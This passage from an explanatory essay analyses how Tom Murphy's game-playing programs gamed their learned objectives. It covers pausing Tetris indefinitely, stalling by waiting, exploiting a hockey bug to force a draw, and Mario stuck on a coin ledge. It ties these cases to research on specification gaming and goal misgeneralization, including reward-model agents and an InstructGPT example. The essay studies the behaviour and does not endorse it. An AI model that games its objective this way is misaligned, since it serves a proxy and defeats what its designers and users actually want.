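Playfun counts only gains when it chooses a move, so a future that ends the game adds nothing. A paused future gains only from the clocks, but that is enough to make pausing the best choice whenever every other future ends badly. In Tetris, pausing remained the best choice permanently once the screen was full, but in Bubble Bobble it was best only until playfun found a better future.

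Pausing gave playfun more time to search, which made it more likely to find a better future. Playfun has to commit to 10 frames of button presses in every round, even if it hasn't found a good move, but those frames do no harm while the game is paused. Over a thousand frames, or 100 rounds, it replaces 12 futures per round, for a total of 1,200. Each round also cuts 10 frames off the start of every future, so the remaining button presses start later in the sequence while the monsters stay frozen. At the paper's usual speed, this would have taken about an hour of computing. Murphy suggested letting playfun add nothing in some rounds, which would give it the extra search time without pausing.

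Readers disagreed about whether a better search would have prevented the Tetris pause. In the LessWrong thread *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*, one commenter blamed the poor stacking on too shallow a search. Another replied that playfun would still have paused even if it had searched deeply enough to make lines. Both could be right, because clearing lines would have kept the game going longer, but Tetris gets faster, and once playfun could no longer avoid losing, only pausing would again have led to a future with a gain.

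In the third video, playfun found another way to avoid losing. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a copy of a public list of unintended behavior in AI systems, dates that video to 2014 and describes an ice hockey game that playfun was about to lose. Playfun exploited a bug that made an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. Most people would call this cheating, but a draw is a better result than a loss, whereas pausing Tetris didn't improve the result at all.

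### When every future was waiting

Playfun could also stall without pausing. During development, Murphy sometimes found that the motif "press no buttons" had taken over the search, so every future consisted of waiting.

Waiting took over through a feedback loop. Clocks rise while the player does nothing, so playfun could judge that waiting had made progress and give the waiting motif more weight. It built new futures mostly from motifs with high weights, so more of the futures consisted of waiting. These waiting futures then supplied more of the candidate moves, which gave playfun more chances to wait and raise the weight again. Playfun changes weights by a factor of 0.8. If it raises a weight by dividing by 0.8, ten increases in a row, which take less than two seconds of play, multiply the weight by about nine.

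Besides limiting each motif's weight, Murphy made playfun build five of its 40 futures from motifs chosen without regard to weight. This kept some other moves in the search. But the objective functions still included the clocks, so waiting counted as a small gain, and playfun could still stall wherever it found nothing better.

### The coin ledge in World 1-2

The program can stall because its objective is bad or because its search misses a good way forward. One part of Super Mario Bros. gives unusually direct evidence about which of these caused the stall.

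In World 1-2, Mario has to get through a tight overhang just as enemies come out of it. Playfun found several solutions, such as waiting, kicking turtles into the enemies, and bouncing off the ceiling onto a turtle. The ledge just after the overhang has four coins but is a dead end. Mario would jump up for the coins, because they raise the score, and then keep jumping against the wall until time ran out. To continue, he had to turn around and drop down among the enemies. Staying on the ledge still looked like progress to playfun because the clocks kept rising and small bugs in the game let the screen scroll a little.

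Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on the overhang and the ledge together, mostly improving the search. He added backtracking because of the ledge, and included replacements with left and right swapped in the hope that Mario would walk off it. The swap didn't work. The long run with 50 futures used about a thousand hours of processor time. Mario took the coins, ran out of time, eventually lost all his lives, started the game again and got stuck on the same ledge.

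While writing the paper, Murphy found the bug in learnfun's weights. His code measured how far each objective function had risen over the recording, but it used zero as every function's starting value. A function that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore got a weight of 0.5, the same as one that rose from 0 to 0.5, when it should have been switched off. Many functions that tracked nothing useful could have had a large influence on Mario's moves.

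After Murphy fixed the bug, Mario jumped up for the coins and almost immediately jumped back down. He finished World 1-2 on the first try, and in each of the roughly three runs Murphy made with the new version. Murphy concluded that simpler search strategies might be enough, and that the orderings and their weights were what needed improving.

This is strong evidence that the faulty weights were keeping Mario on the ledge. The work on the search may still have helped, because playfun had backtracking and many other improvements by then, and the corrected weights might have failed without them. Murphy would have had to try the new weights with an older search to find out. Three successes is also a small number, especially since older versions had sometimes got past the ledge, probably by luck, before getting stuck at a small pit or jumping into an enemy.

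It also doesn't rule out that some search could have succeeded with the old weights. If playfun had searched far enough past the ledge, it might have found gains that outweighed the loss from turning around. How good an objective has to be depends partly on how far ahead the program can search.

Still, more search can worsen the results of a bad objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by using one model to predict what its actions will do and another to evaluate the results. If the evaluating model is biased, better predictions can make the system more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. Playfun's predictions were already perfect, since it tested its moves in the emulator, so on the coin ledge it needed a better way to evaluate the results.

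In Tetris, by contrast, the graphs of the objective functions suggest that some of them included the score, which rises when lines are cleared. With a deeper search, the program would probably have played better using the same functions, even if it had still paused in the end.

### A benchmark or a warning

The LessWrong commenters also disagreed about what the programs were good for. In *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*, one suggested that Murphy had written something close to a paper on friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals match those of people. This commenter argued that a machine that learned the wrong goal had until then been a thought experiment, such as an AI that tries to produce as many smiling faces as possible. In the commenter's view, Murphy had provided a practical test for learning a person's goals, along with a partial solution.

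Another commenter saw nothing friendly in it and thought the programs mainly illustrated how alien a simple maximizer is compared with human thinking. People often object that their own AI would never do anything so stupid, but this one did. The commenter added that simpler and more elegant designs are more likely to behave this way.

The coin ledge is some evidence against that last claim. A coding error seems to have been largely responsible for Mario jumping at a wall until time ran out, even though this looks like a perfect example of alien behavior. Fixing the error did not make the design any more complicated.

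A benchmark is a reasonable idea, but Murphy's results measure the combined performance of learnfun and playfun, not how well learnfun inferred his goals. A proper benchmark would keep the search fixed and compare different ways of learning the objective. Murphy accidentally came close to this when he corrected the weights. Another test would be to check learnfun's orderings against a list of what each memory location means, which he deliberately avoided.

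### Specification gaming or goal misgeneralization

Researchers now call failures like these specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way its author didn't intend. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in a new situation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a platform game called CoinRun. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training "go right" and "get the coin" had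 led to the same place.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example that is closer to learnfun, because it infers a goal from a person's choices and uses no neural network. Alice wants an assistant to book her flights. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. The assistant looks at her past bookings and searches for weights on price, stops and night travel that would explain them. If Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, the assistant might instead settle on 1, −5 and 2. Both sets explain this booking, in which she chose flight A:

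| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the assistant's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 0 | Yes | −7 − 3 = −10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −4 − 5 − 3 = −12 | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | No | −8 − 5 = −13 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

Flight A has the highest total in both columns. It wins under Alice's weights because it has no stops, but it would win under the assistant's weights even with one stop. Suppose Alice can choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one priced at 4 and a night one priced at 9. Under her weights they total −4 and −12, so she would take the daytime flight. Under the assistant's weights they total 4 and 11, so it books the night flight.

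Murphy's recordings have the same ambiguity. While he played, both the clocks and the values that tracked his progress rose, so nothing in the recordings showed which he cared about. When playfun paused the game, the clocks kept rising but the progress values did not. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to pick up a substitute goal more easily if that goal is simple and gives frequent feedback, and a clock that rises on every frame meets both conditions.

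This makes the Tetris pause look like goal misgeneralization, which more varied training should reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent pursued the coin much better when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. But a more varied recording wouldn't get rid of learnfun's clocks. Even if Murphy had paused or lost the game while recording, a clock that kept rising would still have fitted learnfun's rule perfectly and received one of the highest weights, so he would have had to change the rule.

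Specification gaming is therefore the better label for the Tetris pause. Murphy chose the rule that generated the objective functions, although nobody wrote the functions themselves, and under that rule a clock counts as an excellent measure of winning. The Zelda screen number is closer to goal misgeneralization, because its weight depended on where the recording stopped, and a longer recording could have corrected the weight.

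For Shah and colleagues, goal misgeneralization also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning. This condition also counts against applying the term to the Tetris pause, because playfun never cleared a line and there is no evidence that it could have played well with better weights. There is such evidence for the coin ledge, where changing the weights got Mario moving again. But a mistake in the code had caused that problem, so the objective wasn't the one Murphy had meant to specify. The long pause in Bubble Bobble doesn't need either label, because it helped Bub survive and kill three monsters.

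*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together. A designer can specify a goal badly, and the system can then generalize even that goal in an unwanted way. Both could easily happen with learnfun in one game if its inferred goal included a clock, which no recording would rule out, and a position value that happened to rise only in the part Murphy played.

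*Goal Misgeneralisation* shows how easily the labels get mixed up. Its introduction describes specification gaming, despite the title, and its entry for the Tetris pause lists the faulty goal as "Maximize score". Murphy never gave playfun that goal, and pausing would not have raised the score if he had.

### Later systems that learned goals from people

Some of the closest parallels to playfun's stalling come from systems that learned a reward from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict what people want, which is roughly learnfun's job, and an agent tries to get high scores from that model, which is roughly playfun's. *Goal Misgeneralisation* lists several failures from 2017 and 2018 on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent repeatedly moved toward a key without picking it up. In Private Eye it kept looking left and right, and in Pong it bounced the ball back and forth without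 scoring. Like Mario on the coin ledge, these agents repeated something that the learned objective rewarded.

With language models, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues left this question open for InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had mostly involved harmless questions, it could have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model did what the feedback rewarded.

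Shah and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to keep every goal that fits the training data and ask a person when those goals conflict. Learnfun already does the first part by keeping many different orderings, but playfun just adds up their results. In the paused Tetris game, the clocks would have been rising while the score stayed the same, and a program could have treated that as a reason to stop and ask. However, orderings conflict all the time in normal play, for instance whenever Mario steps back from an obstacle. Shah and colleagues also warn that a system that waits for unanimous agreement may be too cautious.

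The comparison with neural networks is limited because learnfun writes its objective functions to a file, as lists of memory locations with weights, and playfun follows them exactly. The CoinRun agent has no such list, so researchers have to infer its goal from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to decide whether their agent was heading right or for the wall at the end of the level. Murphy could have answered a similar question about Mario by opening the file and looking up the addresses.
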